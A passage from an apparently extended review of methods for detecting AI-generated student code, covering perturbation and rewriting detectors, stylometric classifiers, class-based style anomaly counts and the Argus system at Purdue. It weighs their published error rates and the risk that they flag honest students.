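| Java | 0.82 | 15% | 5% |
| JavaScript | 0.81 | 21% | 15% |

These are among the few published error rates for this family of detectors, and they are too high to support accusations. In a Python class of 200 students, 20 of whom submitted AI-generated code, the detector would catch 19 but also flag about 25 honest students, so more than half of the flagged submissions would be honest work. The comparison with GPTZero also varies by language. GPTZero scored 0.90 on C, close to the new detector, but 0.28 on Java.

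Even the 0.87 comes from favourable conditions. Text-davinci-003 wrote the AI programs and was also the main scoring model. CodeBERT was trained on 80% of the same dataset, which included a lot of similar human code, before it filled any gaps. Some of the AI samples were translations of code from one programming language to another, which isn't how students normally get answers to exercises.

### DetectCodeGPT: adding spaces and blank lines

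Shi and colleagues avoid refilling altogether. They first compared 10,000 Python functions from GitHub with versions that CodeLlama wrote from the same headers and comments. Averaged over all tokens, the AI code had a log-probability 0.83 higher than the human code. For keywords the gap was 0.43, and for whitespace it was 1.61, the largest of any category. Models lay code out very regularly, and people much less so. Their detector, DetectCodeGPT, disturbs the layout:

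1. For each of 50 copies, it chooses at random between adding spaces and adding line breaks.
2. If it adds spaces, it picks half of the places where a space could go and inserts three on average. If it adds line breaks, it inserts two on average after half of the lines.
3. It divides the average log-rank of the copies by the log-rank of the original. A high ratio points to AI.

Suppose an AI-generated program has a log-rank of 0.3 and its copies with extra spaces average 0.6, a ratio of 2. A student's program with irregular spacing might start at 0.8 and rise to 1.0, a ratio of 1.25. The extra spaces rarely change what a program does, so they don't cause problems like the missing variable `v`.

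The test covered two collections of open-source Python functions, CodeSearchNet and The Stack, and six open generators with up to 7 billion parameters. Each generator wrote code at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Each of the 24 combinations had 500 human and 500 AI samples of at most 128 tokens. DetectCodeGPT had a mean AUROC of 0.83, against 0.77 for plain log-rank and 0.64 for DetectGPT. Its mean fell from 0.91 at the lower temperature to 0.75 at the higher one, where more random token choices also make a model's layout less regular.

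Each generator again scored its own code. Detection performance sometimes fell only slightly when a different model did the scoring. With StarCoder as the scoring model, the detector reached 0.93 on StarCoder's own code, 0.92 on WizardCoder's and 0.87 on CodeLlama's. Shi and colleagues give no error rate at a fixed threshold, so it is unknown how many honest programmers the detector would flag.

### Having a model rewrite the program

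Ye and colleagues have a model rewrite the whole program, then measure how much of the original is left. They hypothesize that a model has a consistent coding style, so it will change AI code less than human code.

1. The detector removes comments and blank lines from the submission.
2. A language model explains what the code does and then rewrites it.
3. A second, smaller model, GraphCodeBERT, turns the original and the rewrite into vectors, and the detector computes the cosine similarity between them.
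4. The detector repeats this up to eight times and averages the similarities. A high average points to AI.

In one example, GPT-3.5 rewrote an AI-generated function that computes Catalan numbers, a standard sequence in combinatorics, and changed only the inner loop. When it rewrote a human-written function that checks a heap, a tree-like data structure, it renamed the variables and moved the logic into a nested helper function.

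This method doesn't need token probabilities, so a commercial chatbot can do the rewriting. The AI-generated code came from CodeLlama-13B, StarChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With CodeLlama as the rewriter, the average AUROC on APPS rose from 0.74 with two rewrites to 0.78 with four and 0.80 with eight, and on MBPP it rose from 0.75 to 0.78 and 0.82. For C++ code, AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, depending on the generator. Ye and colleagues report only AUROC, so this method has no published false-positive rate either.

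Rewriting the code and measuring similarity both contribute to the method's performance. On GPT-4's solutions to APPS problems, the full method scored 0.75. Replacing the rewriting with DetectGPT's gap filling lowered the score to 0.53, and replacing the similarity measure with a comparison of log-ranks lowered it to 0.68.

The rewriter's style also has to resemble the generator's. On CodeLlama's MBPP solutions, detection scored 0.86 with CodeLlama as the rewriter and 0.68 with GPT-3.5. A teacher who doesn't know which model a student used can't pick the right rewriter. Ye and colleagues found correct AI solutions harder to detect than incorrect ones, probably because correct solutions resemble human ones more closely. Models now get introductory exercises right almost every time, so teachers will rarely see the incorrect AI solutions that are easier to detect.

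### Computing cost

Few of these papers report how long it takes to check one submission. Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured the times below for DetectGPT and DetectCodeGPT on an A100 card in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. The time for Fast-DetectGPT, from *Codetector* (Adham, Duwe and Hoos, 2026), is an average over five methods that don't alter the code, measured on a faster H100 card.

| Method | Work per submission | Time per submission |
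|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | refill and score about 100 copies | about 153 seconds |
| Fast-DetectGPT | one scoring pass | about 0.27 seconds |
| DetectGPT4Code | 20 refills by a 6-billion-parameter model, 21 scorings by a small one | not reported |
| AIGCode Detector | refill by CodeBERT, scoring by text-davinci-003 | not reported |
| DetectCodeGPT | 51 scorings, no refilling | about 12 seconds |
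| Rewriting | up to eight explanations and rewrites | not reported |

Adham and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to generate one code sample. At that rate, eight rewrites would take about half a minute per submission, or more than an hour and a half for a class of 200, and generating the explanations would add to that. The detector could run overnight, so running time is a weaker objection to these methods than their error rates.

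### What later tests found

All these results come from generators from 2022 to 2024, which are far weaker than the models students use now. Later evidence is patchy and mostly less favourable than the results in the original papers.

DetectCodeGPT has the most mixed record. In the eight-language test by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, it did well in C and C++ but poorly in Python, the only language Shi and colleagues had tested. Differences between the two tests could explain the poor result. Shi and colleagues took functions from GitHub projects and mostly used each generator to score its own code, while Xu, Zhang and colleagues used programming puzzles and scoring models unrelated to GPT-3.5. The test by Xu, Zhang and colleagues is closer to a teacher's situation. In a 2026 test, DetectCodeGPT flagged nearly everything as AI-generated.

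Ashkenazi and colleagues treated Ye and colleagues' rewriting method as the best existing one, and their own task reconstruction method beat it on both APPS and MBPP, using one reconstructed task where Ye and colleagues used eight rewrites. The comparison isn't exact, because Ye and colleagues had used only about 40% of the data. They also hadn't released their code, so Ashkenazi and colleagues copied the published figures instead of running the method again.

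Adham and colleagues ran the largest test, on 113,776 AI samples from 17 models, most of them open. They included Fast-DetectGPT but none of the four versions for code. The newer methods had an average AUROC of about 0.83 and a maximum of 0.97, reached at a fairly high temperature. So Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao and colleagues developed for prose, seems to do about as well on code as detectors built for code, with much less computation. The caveat about scoring models applies here too, since results were generally better when the model that generated the code also scored it. Adham and colleagues point out that checking student work requires a low false-positive rate, but they report their main results as AUROCs.

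Detection often worked better on newly collected problems than on old benchmarks, in some combinations by more than 0.40 in AUROC. One explanation is that a model that saw a problem in training partly reproduces memorized human solutions, which makes its output look human. The evidence is mixed, because Stack Overflow questions from before and after ChatGPT's release gave about the same results. If the explanation is right, detection would probably work less well in introductory courses, because solutions to their standard exercises are all over the web and any model will have seen many of them.

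### When formatters or short programs remove the signal

DetectCodeGPT relies on people spacing their code less regularly than a model does. Many editors can run a formatter every time a student saves a file. In Python, a formatter such as Black turns `v-x` into `v - x` and removes surplus blank lines. The student still decides where to leave a single blank line, but the formatter removes most of the irregular spacing and makes honest work as regular as a model's. This probably causes more false positives, concentrated among students who follow good advice to use a formatter. Shi and colleagues didn't test formatted code, but they do show a human-written function with neat spacing and blank lines that DetectCodeGPT and two other detectors classified as AI.

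The other methods don't rely on layout. Ye and colleagues delete blank lines before rewriting, and line refilling changes the statements themselves. Conventional code weakens these methods. If a student follows the lecture notes closely, almost any refill makes the program less ordinary, just as with AI code, so the original ranks first among its variants. A rewriting model will probably change such a program little, too. Renaming identifiers can also weaken detection. When Ye and colleagues replaced half of the identifiers in AI code with meaningless ones, their detector did no better than guessing.

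Short programs contain too little code for any of these methods. The student's five-line answer at the start has no blank lines, and only one minus sign and one equals sign to put spaces around. DetectGPT4Code masks eight lines, which is more than the whole function. The last 10% of a 40-token program is only four tokens.

Fast-DetectGPT's scoring formula shows why better engineering won't make detection reliable on short exercises. Suppose an exercise leaves its author nine free choices, each between a token with a probability of 0.8 and one with 0.2. An AI answer that always takes the likelier token scores 1.5, compared with 3.0 over 36 choices. A student whose choices followed those probabilities would write the same nine tokens 13% of the time (0.8⁹), but would match all 36 only 0.03% of the time. With nine choices, a threshold low enough to catch the AI answer would therefore also flag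 about one honest student in eight.

The rewriting results on MBPP are a partial exception, since they were no worse than those on APPS even though MBPP's exercises are simpler. Comparing whole programs may preserve some information that token scores lose. But MBPP's human solutions weren't written by classmates who had just been taught the same material. When a whole class has learned one way to write a loop, a rewriting model will probably leave many of the students' programs nearly unchanged.

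## Style features of human and AI code

Stylometry means identifying an author from measurable writing habits. A stylometric detector turns each program into a list of numbers, such as the average line length or the number of loops, and a classifier learns which combinations are typical of people and which are typical of models. Computing the numbers doesn't require a language model, and a teacher can check them by hand.

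The method comes from research on telling programmers apart. Choi and Mohaisen, in *Attributing ChatGPT-generated Source Codes*, describe an earlier system that identified the right author among 1,600 C++ programmers more than 92% of the time. AI detection is a different problem, because the classifier has to treat all people as one author, however much their habits differ, and all models as another.

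### Layout, words and structure

Layout features describe the code's line length, blank lines, indentation with tabs or spaces, and bracket placement. Lexical features describe its names, keywords and comments. Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree of statements and expressions that a parser builds from the code. Reformatting a file changes its layout features but not its AST. A detector can measure the tree's depth or count how often each type of node, such as a loop or an assignment, occurs.

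Suppose an exercise asks for the sum of all palindromic numbers (numbers that read the same backwards) between two bounds. Idialu, Mathews and colleagues (2024), in *Whodunit*, show a human and a ChatGPT solution to a similar problem, and the two programs here imitate that pair. The first is in the style of the human one:

```python
a, b = map(int, input().split())
s = 0
for i in range(a, b+1):
    if str(i) == str(i)[::-1]:
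        s += i
print(s)
```

The second is in the style of ChatGPT, with a comment added:

```python
def is_palindrome(number):
    # Check whether the number reads the same backwards
    text = str(number)
    return text == text[::-1]

def sum_palindromes(start, end):
    total = 0
    for number in range(start, end + 1):
        if is_palindrome(number):
            total += number
    return total

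start, end = map(int, input().split())
print(sum_palindromes(start, end))
```

"Lines of code" in this table leaves out blank lines and comments.

| Kind | Feature | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Average length of a line of code, in characters | 18.7 | 28.2 |
| Layout | Blank lines per line of code | 0 | 0.18 |
| Lexical | Average length of the names the author chose | 1.0 | 7.3 |
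| Lexical | Comment lines as a share of all lines | 0 | 0.07 |
| Syntactic | Function definitions per line of code | 0 | 0.18 |
| Syntactic | Function calls per line of code | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Syntactic | Deepest nesting of functions, loops and conditions | 2 | 3 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the AST, in levels below the root | 7 | 7 |

### How a decision tree uses the numbers

A decision tree sorts programs by a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature. To choose a test, the training procedure tries every feature with every possible cutoff and keeps the pair that produces the purest groups. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of AI programs in a group. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group that is all AI or all human.

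In an invented training set of 10 human and 10 AI programs, the question "Is the average line longer than 22 characters?" puts 2 human and 8 AI programs on the "yes" side and 8 human and 2 AI programs on the "no" side. Impurity falls from 0.5 in the full set to 0.32 in each group. A second question for the "yes" side, "Is there more than one function per ten lines?", might then separate out one of the two human programs. The finished tree flags 8 of the 10 AI programs and 1 of the 10 human ones.

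This tree passes the first palindrome program and flags the second. It also flags the honest student's five-line answer to the list exercise at the start, which averages 23.6 characters per line and contains one function. But the exercise required a function, and the instructor presumably supplied its 22-character name, so the line length and function density that led to the flag came from the assignment.

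### *Whodunit*: 140 features on CodeChef problems

Idialu and colleagues collected 399 Python problems from CodeChef, a competitive programming site. For each problem they took two correct human solutions from 2020, before GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-4 write two more. That gave 798 human and 798 AI programs. They removed all comments because GPT-4 comments either almost nothing or nearly every line, depending on the prompt.

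The study computed 31 basic features, which grew to 140 because some have many variants, such as a separate frequency for each of 28 keywords. The classifier was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their scores. The study split the data into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. All solutions to a problem stayed in the same part, so no test problem appeared in the training data.

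Idialu and colleagues don't report false-positive rates (FPRs). The last column gives estimates from the formula FPR ≈ TPR × (1 − precision) / precision, which applies when there are equal numbers of human and AI programs.

| Test | Precision | TPR | F1 | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9% |
| Without blank-line and whitespace features | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 11% |
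| Correct solutions only (596 programs) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 13% |
| Random sample of the same size | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 13% |
| Easy problems only | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 14% |
| Medium problems only | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 12% |
| Hard problems only | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 11% |

The easy problems are closest to coursework. At those rates, in a class of 200 with 20 AI submissions, the detector would catch 18 of them and flag about 25 honest students. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest students, but the study doesn't report TPR at a low FPR. It reports an AUROC of 0.91, but AUROC equals accuracy in every comparison in the paper. That would happen if the team had calculated AUROC from final verdicts instead of scores, in which case the true AUROC is probably higher.

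The classifier did about as well on correct programs as on a mixed sample of the same size, which rules out bug detection as the explanation for its accuracy. This test was needed because GPT-4 often failed, with both of its solutions passing the public tests on only 137 of the 399 problems.

Average line length was the most important feature, with longer lines pointing to GPT-4. Function definitions also pointed to GPT-4, while short names pointed to a person. Idialu and colleagues then removed the two features they considered easiest to manipulate, the density of blank lines and the ratio of whitespace to other characters. F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. This is a weak test of robustness because it kept line length, which a student can reduce almost as easily by renaming variables.

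In one false positive, a human-written program had a 13-line function and an average line length of about 25 characters, both of which the classifier counted toward GPT-4 authorship. A human reader might well have disagreed, since the program has variable names like `h1` and stray spaces before the colons.

The human programs are also a poor stand-in for students' work. People in a programming contest have little reason to write functions or descriptive names, while introductory courses teach both. Idialu and colleagues didn't test the classifier on beginners' programs. They expect it to do fairly well in introductory courses because the problems are similarly easy, but they concede that the contest solutions may not represent beginners' work.

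### Java and C++ programs from ChatGPT

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminating Human-authored from ChatGPT-Generated Code Via Discernable Feature Analysis*, compared code from individual GitHub accounts with code from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested lexical features as one group and layout and structural features as another. The figures are accuracies for the best classifier in each language.

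| Language | Classifier | Lexical only | Layout and structure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | single decision tree | 97.4% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| C++ | random forest | 91.7% | 86.7% | 93.0% |

A random forest combines the predictions of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Word features were more informative than layout features in both languages, and using both helped a little.

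Li and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT used longer, more meaningful names and followed coding standards more closely than people did. It tended to use newer language features, such as `auto` in C++, which lets the compiler work out a variable's type. People left in unused variables and old code they had commented out. Their files depended on one another, and they wrote debugging messages to a log, while ChatGPT printed them to the screen.

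Some of these differences probably come from the task. The human code came from software projects, while ChatGPT was translating code snippets or solving textbook and contest problems. A student's homework also prints to the screen and rarely depends on other files, so it would resemble ChatGPT's code in those two ways.

Choi and Mohaisen compared human C++ solutions to Google Code Jam problems from 2017 to 2019 with GPT-3.5's solutions to the same problems. Their dataset had 6,000 programs, half human and half AI. A random forest using layout, lexical and syntactic features distinguished the two with 87% accuracy on problems left out of its training data.

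Accuracy on individual problems varied widely around that average. In the combined test, it ranged from 57% on one problem to 97.5% on another. Training and testing on each year separately gave a range from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 99%. Good results on one assignment would therefore give a teacher little reason to trust the detector on the next.

One cause may be that ChatGPT doesn't have a single style. Choi and Mohaisen trained a classifier to recognize 204 human programmers, then had it match each ChatGPT program to the programmer whose code it most resembled. It matched 500 ChatGPT programs for one 2017 problem to 27 people, and 200 programs for a 2018 problem to 43. A few styles usually dominated, which is why detection works at all. But the experiment also means that some people's ordinary style is close to one of ChatGPT's common ones, which would put them at greater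 risk of a false flag.

### Indentation and comments in 2026 tests

The highest scores for style features come from Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*. They trained a random forest on 500,000 programs, mostly in Python, and tested it on another 100,000 from the same benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.995, an F1 of 0.971 and a precision of 0.961, which together imply an FPR of about 4%. The most important features were the average numbers of spaces and tabs at the start of a line, the share of blank lines and the estimated depth of the AST.

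Indentation may separate the two groups so well because of how the benchmark's programs were collected. Older human code often has tabs, for example, while models nearly always indent Python with four spaces, as do most students' editors. Xu and colleagues report in *From Tokens to Files* that a classifier using only whitespace had an average AUROC of just 0.60 on other data. Nirob and colleagues suggest that their features are more sensitive to a change of data than a neural model's, but they tested on only one benchmark.

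Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, looked for features that would survive such a change. SemEval-2026 Task 13 was a competition in which the test data included languages and kinds of code missing from the training data. The team began with about 30 features and kept two:

- the share of lines that are comments
- the share of words in those comments that are verbs

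In the second palindrome program, 1 of 14 lines is a comment (0.07), and 2 of the comment's 8 words, "check" and "reads", are verbs (0.25). A decision tree that applies at most two tests to these values had a macro F1 of 0.656 on the official test set. More flexible classifiers did worse, with 0.623 for a random forest and 0.603 for a small neural network.

Two hand-written rules raised the tree's score to 0.674, which placed the system in the top 15% of entries. One flags a program that has a line with only the name of a programming language, a leftover from a chatbot's formatting. The other flags a program if more than 30% of its lines look like ordinary prose. On the training data, the prose rule flagged about 10% of AI programs and only 0.1% of human ones. In a classroom it would catch far fewer AI programs, because a program with loose prose in it won't run and most students would notice.

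A macro F1 of 0.67 is too low for a teacher to rely on, but the comment features, with one more feature added, scored almost the same on the test set (0.64) as on validation data (0.65). The score of a classifier built on GraphCodeBERT fell from 0.98 on validation data to 0.25 on a sample of the test set. Yotkova and colleagues attribute this drop largely to the training data, which was 91% Python. They suggest that indentation may be a strong signal in Python but a much weaker one in C# or JavaScript.

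### Authorship, skill or the course?

A style feature can differ between human and AI programs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the kind of human code in the comparison. Function length, for example, points in opposite directions in different studies. In *Whodunit*, longer functions pointed to GPT-4. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a benchmark of code quality, every model wrote functions about half as long as people's, with about half as many branches. The likely reason is that *Whodunit* compared GPT-4's code with contest programs, many of which have no functions at all, so any function looks long beside them.

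Style also depends on the programmer's skill. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) reports that the most common faults in hard-to-read human code are missing comments and inconsistent style, while hard-to-read model code more often has redundant comments and needless complexity. A student who learns to comment code and format it consistently therefore loses some signs of human authorship. A detector that learned those signs from careless code would probably flag more honest students at the end of a course than at the beginning, especially the best-prepared ones.

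Formatters remove some of a programmer's personal habits. In *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification*, Balla, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli (2024) tested how well a classifier could tell individual Python programmers apart. Its accuracy fell from 68% on the original files to 53% after the formatter Black had rewritten them. Layout was therefore a good part of each person's style, though names and structure still identified many programmers. Some detectors treat a formatter's output as evidence of AI. *AICD Bench* (2026) includes a chatbot prompt for judging code that lists traces of Black, tidy imports and spotless spacing among the signs of an AI author.

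Wording can mislead in the same way. *Droid* (2025), the benchmark that Nirob and colleagues used, includes a human-written Java program that a detector labelled as AI. The likely causes were a run of spaces in a comment and phrases that models often use to explain code.

Course rules and starter code have a similar effect. If an instructor requires a comment on every function, the share of comments mostly measures whether students followed the rule. If the instructor hands out function headers, name length, line length and the number of functions partly reflect the instructor's style. A detector could leave out the supplied lines, and a teacher could compare each feature with what the class normally writes, but neither would help much with very short exercises. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) reports that even among human authors, CodeBERT identified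 the writer of a snippet 45% of the time when it had under 50 tokens and 64% when it had over 1,000.

### Do the old markers survive in newer models?

Teachers often treat heavy commenting as a sign of ChatGPT. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) measured what share of each model's code tokens were inside comments, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one asking for no comments:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | No comments requested |
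|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.7% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 39.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 0.1% |

Heavy commenting is therefore characteristic of particular models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and GPT-5.4-Nano come from the same company but are near opposite ends of the range in how much they comment. A simple instruction reduced comments to almost nothing in five of the seven models.

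Other features vary just as much. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had several models solve the entry-level Python exercises in MBPP. GPT-5's programs averaged 18 lines, and all of them had a docstring (a description in quotation marks, usually at the top of a function). Grok 4 Fast's programs averaged 7 lines, and only 17% had a docstring. A detector that relied on docstrings would catch GPT-5's programs but miss most of Grok's. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) also reports consistent differences between models in code length, indentation and commenting.

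Some differences go beyond comments and layout. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type annotations, replaced local names with `v0`, `v1` and so on, and standardized the formatting, a trained classifier could still tell most pairs of models apart. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* found something similar for people and models. Most of the gap was in the choice of names, but a smaller structural difference remained in every language tested.

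None of these studies asked a model to write like a beginner, which a student can do with one sentence. Idialu and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was an expert Python programmer, so their classifier may have learned some style features that came from the prompt. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT no instructions about style and warn that such instructions could undermine their results. The comment figures suggest that the surface style of most models' code would change readily if the prompt asked for it. Whether the structural differences would also disappear is untested.

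## Comparing a submission with the class and with AI solutions

A teacher has the syllabus, the rest of the class's submissions and the text of the assignment, all of which a general detector lacks. The teacher can use the syllabus and the other submissions to find code that departs from what the course taught. The teacher can also have a few models solve the assignment and look for students' programs that resemble the models' answers.

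### Counting departures from the class's style

A style anomaly is a feature of a program that the course hasn't taught or that the class doesn't normally use. *Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection* (Vahid, Pang and Denzler, 2024) describes a tool that counts these anomalies. The tool grew out of work at the University of California, Riverside, on catching students who copied from answer sites or paid someone else to write their programs.

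The tool checks about 20 features in each of four languages. A C++ course might teach students to write `cout` instead of `std::cout`, to access list items with `v.at(i)` instead of `v[i]`, and to end loops with a condition instead of using `while (true)` and a `break`. Each departure from the taught style normally adds one point, but the instructor can raise any feature's weight. Vahid and colleagues forbid square brackets in their own course and give them a higher weight, such as 5. A program with three uses of `std::`, one `while (true)` loop and two pairs of brackets would then score 3 + 1 + 10 = 14.

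The tool also turns the counts into a "concern" value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means one standard deviation above the class average and 1 means two. In a class of 100, typically 5 to 10 students had values above 0.7, and the team read those students' programs.

Because this scale is relative to the class, it gets worse at singling out AI users as more students use AI. Suppose every honest student has 1 anomaly and every AI user has 10. If 5% of the class use AI, the average is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 1.96, so an AI user is more than four standard deviations above the average and gets the maximum value. If 45% use AI, the average is 5.05 and the standard deviation is 4.48, so an AI user is only 1.1 standard deviations above the average and gets 0.55, which is too low to attract attention.

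*ChatGPT and Cheat Detection in CS1 Using a Program Autograding System*, an earlier white paper by Vahid, Areizaga and Pang (2023), allows a rough check of the error rates. They had one student play 20 different students, opening a new ChatGPT session for each and pasting in ten C++ assignments. They considered a score above 5 worth examining. Nineteen of the 20 simulated students scored above 5 at least once, but only 58 of the 200 programs did, so the false-negative rate for a single program was 71%.

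For one of the assignments, the white paper also gives the scores of a real class of 100. One student scored 10 and admitted that a friend had done the programming. Of the other 99, 90 scored 0 and nobody scored more than 2. Flagging every score of 1 or more would have caught 15 of the 20 ChatGPT programs for that assignment, but also flagged 9% of the honest students. Flagging only scores of 3 or more would have flagged none of the honest students, but caught only two of the ChatGPT programs.

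Adding up the evidence over a term catches more AI users, but it also gives honest students more chances to be flagged. If each honest student had an independent 1% chance of scoring above 5 on each assignment, about 10% would do so at least once in ten assignments.

*Style Anomalies Can Suggest Cheating in CS1 Programs* (Denzler, Vahid and Pang, 2024) reports a later test. CS1 is the usual name for a first programming course. According to the summary in *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026), 44% of ChatGPT's code triggered the checks. In the latest offering of the course, 26% of submissions had high anomaly counts. That isn't a false-positive rate, because an unknown number of those students had presumably copied or used AI.

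Prior experience is the most obvious innocent cause of a high count. Vahid and colleagues met a few students who had used advanced techniques and could easily explain them. They therefore use a second measure, which compares a student's code with that student's own usual style. The tool finds the student's usual choice on each of about 30 features and counts departures from it. A student who learned C++ at school will differ from the class in the same way all term, while one who copies from several sources may indent by three spaces in one program and four in the next.

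The team couldn't recall an innocent case of such inconsistency, but they mostly looked for it in students whom other measures had already flagged. A student who changes editors during a term would probably trigger this check too.

Over three terms of about 100 students each, the team sanctioned 30 students. Style was the main evidence in about two thirds of the cases, and all 30 eventually admitted cheating. This suggests that few, if any, of the accusations were wrong. But the team had also read the students' development histories and talked to them, so we can't tell from this how accurate the anomaly counts are by themselves. Many of the cases also involved answer sites, hired programmers or friends instead of AI.

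Karnalim, Toba and Johan (2024), in *Detecting AI Assisted Submissions in Introductory Programming via Code Anomaly*, avoid using student submissions as a reference. Their detector uses 34 features covering constants, data structures, branches, loops, functions and other parts of a program. On three datasets it reached a top-K precision of 89%, meaning that 89% of the K most anomalous submissions were AI-assisted. If a class had 20 AI-assisted submissions and K were 20, the top 20 would contain about 18 of them and about two written without AI. A teacher doesn't know how many submissions are AI-assisted, so doesn't know how far down the ranking to read.

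The detector was about 25% less effective when students could discuss the work and use the internet. Its effectiveness fell by about as much again when students used AI for only some of the tasks. Precision would fall from 89% to about 50% if these are relative drops, or to about 39% if they are percentage points. Ordinary homework usually allows both conditions, so these lower figures are more relevant to a teacher than the 89%.

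### How Argus scores a student

Argus combines style anomalies with a record of how each program developed. Racovan and colleagues built it at Purdue University and used it in spring 2026 in a C course with several hundred students and 13 homework assignments a semester. Students work on a university server, which saves a copy of their code every time they compile it against the tests. Argus checks all the saved versions, so it can find suspicious code that a student later deleted.

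1. Argus searches each version for C features that the course doesn't teach and for patterns that go against its conventions. One indicator is `inline`, a keyword for speeding up function calls that is common in professional code but has no use in these assignments. Comments that mention an AI model by name also count.
2. Each indicator has a weight that reflects how often the staff saw it in AI-generated code. They had given earlier assignments to current models and studied the output.
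3. For each indicator, Argus finds the 10th percentile of the counts in the class and subtracts it from every student's count. If an assignment requires a feature and nearly everyone uses it at least twice, the first two uses add nothing.
4. Argus scales the weight by the inverse of the indicator's prevalence, which is the share of the class whose code contains it. A rare feature therefore counts for more than a common one.
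5. Two measures of speed add to the score. The first is the time between the first saved version and the final submission, compared with a threshold that depends on how long the class's programs are. The second looks for bursts, in which a student adds at least 30 new lines at a rate of 15 or more a minute.
6. The total is the student's H-score. Staff see a ranking of the class and can open the code behind each indicator. They have to review a case by hand before taking any action.

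Suppose that `inline` has a basic weight of 0.1 and that 4 students in a class of 100 use it (invented figures). Dividing by the share of students who use it, 0.04, raises the weight to 2.5, so a student who uses it three times gets 7.5 points. If 40 students used it, the weight would be 0.25 and the same code would get 0.75 points. The lower score makes sense if the assignment itself leads students to the feature, but it works in the students' favour if all 40 used the same kind of model. Subtracting the 10th percentile doesn't lower scores in this way until nine tenths of the class use the feature.

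The burst rule is simpler and depends on both the number of new lines and how quickly they appear. It flags 40 new lines in two minutes (20 lines a minute), but not 40 lines in four minutes or 25 lines at any speed. A student who drafts code in another editor and pastes it in can trigger the rule without cheating.

In the 2026 review, three staff members independently examined the 300 students with the highest overall scores, plus anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment. They then met to agree on a verdict and gave students what Racovan and colleagues call "extreme benefit of the doubt". Each reviewer spent about eight hours, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student. Reading a raw code history without the tool took at least ten minutes.

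The reviewers flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm, or 45.7%. Among the 150 students with the highest scores, they found the evidence too weak for only four. In those cases, either the bursts came from text copied from the assignment description, or the student used untaught features coherently throughout, as an experienced programmer would.

### Do the scores measure AI use?

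Racovan and colleagues also ran Argus on the course's earlier spring semesters, apart from 2021. That gave them 3,893 student-semesters (one student in one semester) and 42,695 homework submissions. The last column shows the correlation between students' average H-scores and their results in written, supervised exams.

| Spring semester | Mean H-score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
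| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.161 (one exam only) |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

Features that the staff had picked out of AI-generated code became far more common, even though the instructor was the same and the assignments were similar. This is hard to explain unless students were using AI. But the study can't show how often Argus is wrong about an individual student, because it has no ground truth on who used AI.

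The reviewers' verdicts can't fill that gap, because the reviewers were judging evidence that Argus had selected. They agreed with the tool on 146 of the top 150 students, but they could have found the evidence persuasive even when a student was honest. Suppose none of the 317 unflagged students had used AI. If 10 of the 267 flagged students were honest, the false-positive rate would be 10/327, or about 3%. If 50 were honest, it would be 50/367, or about 14%. The reviewers' caution makes the lower figure more plausible, but the data are compatible with either.

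Racovan and colleagues take the low average scores in 2020 and 2022 as a sign that the false-positive rate is low, since students then had little access to capable models. But the average can be low even when some students have high scores. In a class of 600, the average would be 1.1 if every student scored about 1, or if 580 students scored 0 and 20 scored 33, and those 20 would look very suspicious. Some students did score high in the earlier offerings, where the maximum was 40 to 45, compared with 81 in 2026.

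A direct test would be to count how many students in 2020 and 2022 exceeded the lowest score that led to a flag in 2026. Better still, the staff could review a mix of old and new submissions without knowing which year each came from. The study did neither, and nobody reviewed the older submissions by hand.

The scaling in step 4 also complicates the comparison between years. In the example above, `inline` adds 0.3 points to the class average whether 4 or 40 students use it, because the weight falls as the number of users rises. If Argus applies the scaling exactly as described, a higher mean doesn't directly measure how many students used AI. It could come from more kinds of indicator, more uses per student or faster work.

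The exam results are the best evidence that H-scores now measure something real. If high scores had always indicated weak programming, the negative correlation should also have appeared in 2020 and 2022, although scores varied so little in those years that it would have been hard to see. In 2020 the correlation was slightly positive, possibly because the students who used untaught features then were the experienced ones, who are also the students Argus is most likely to flag wrongly.

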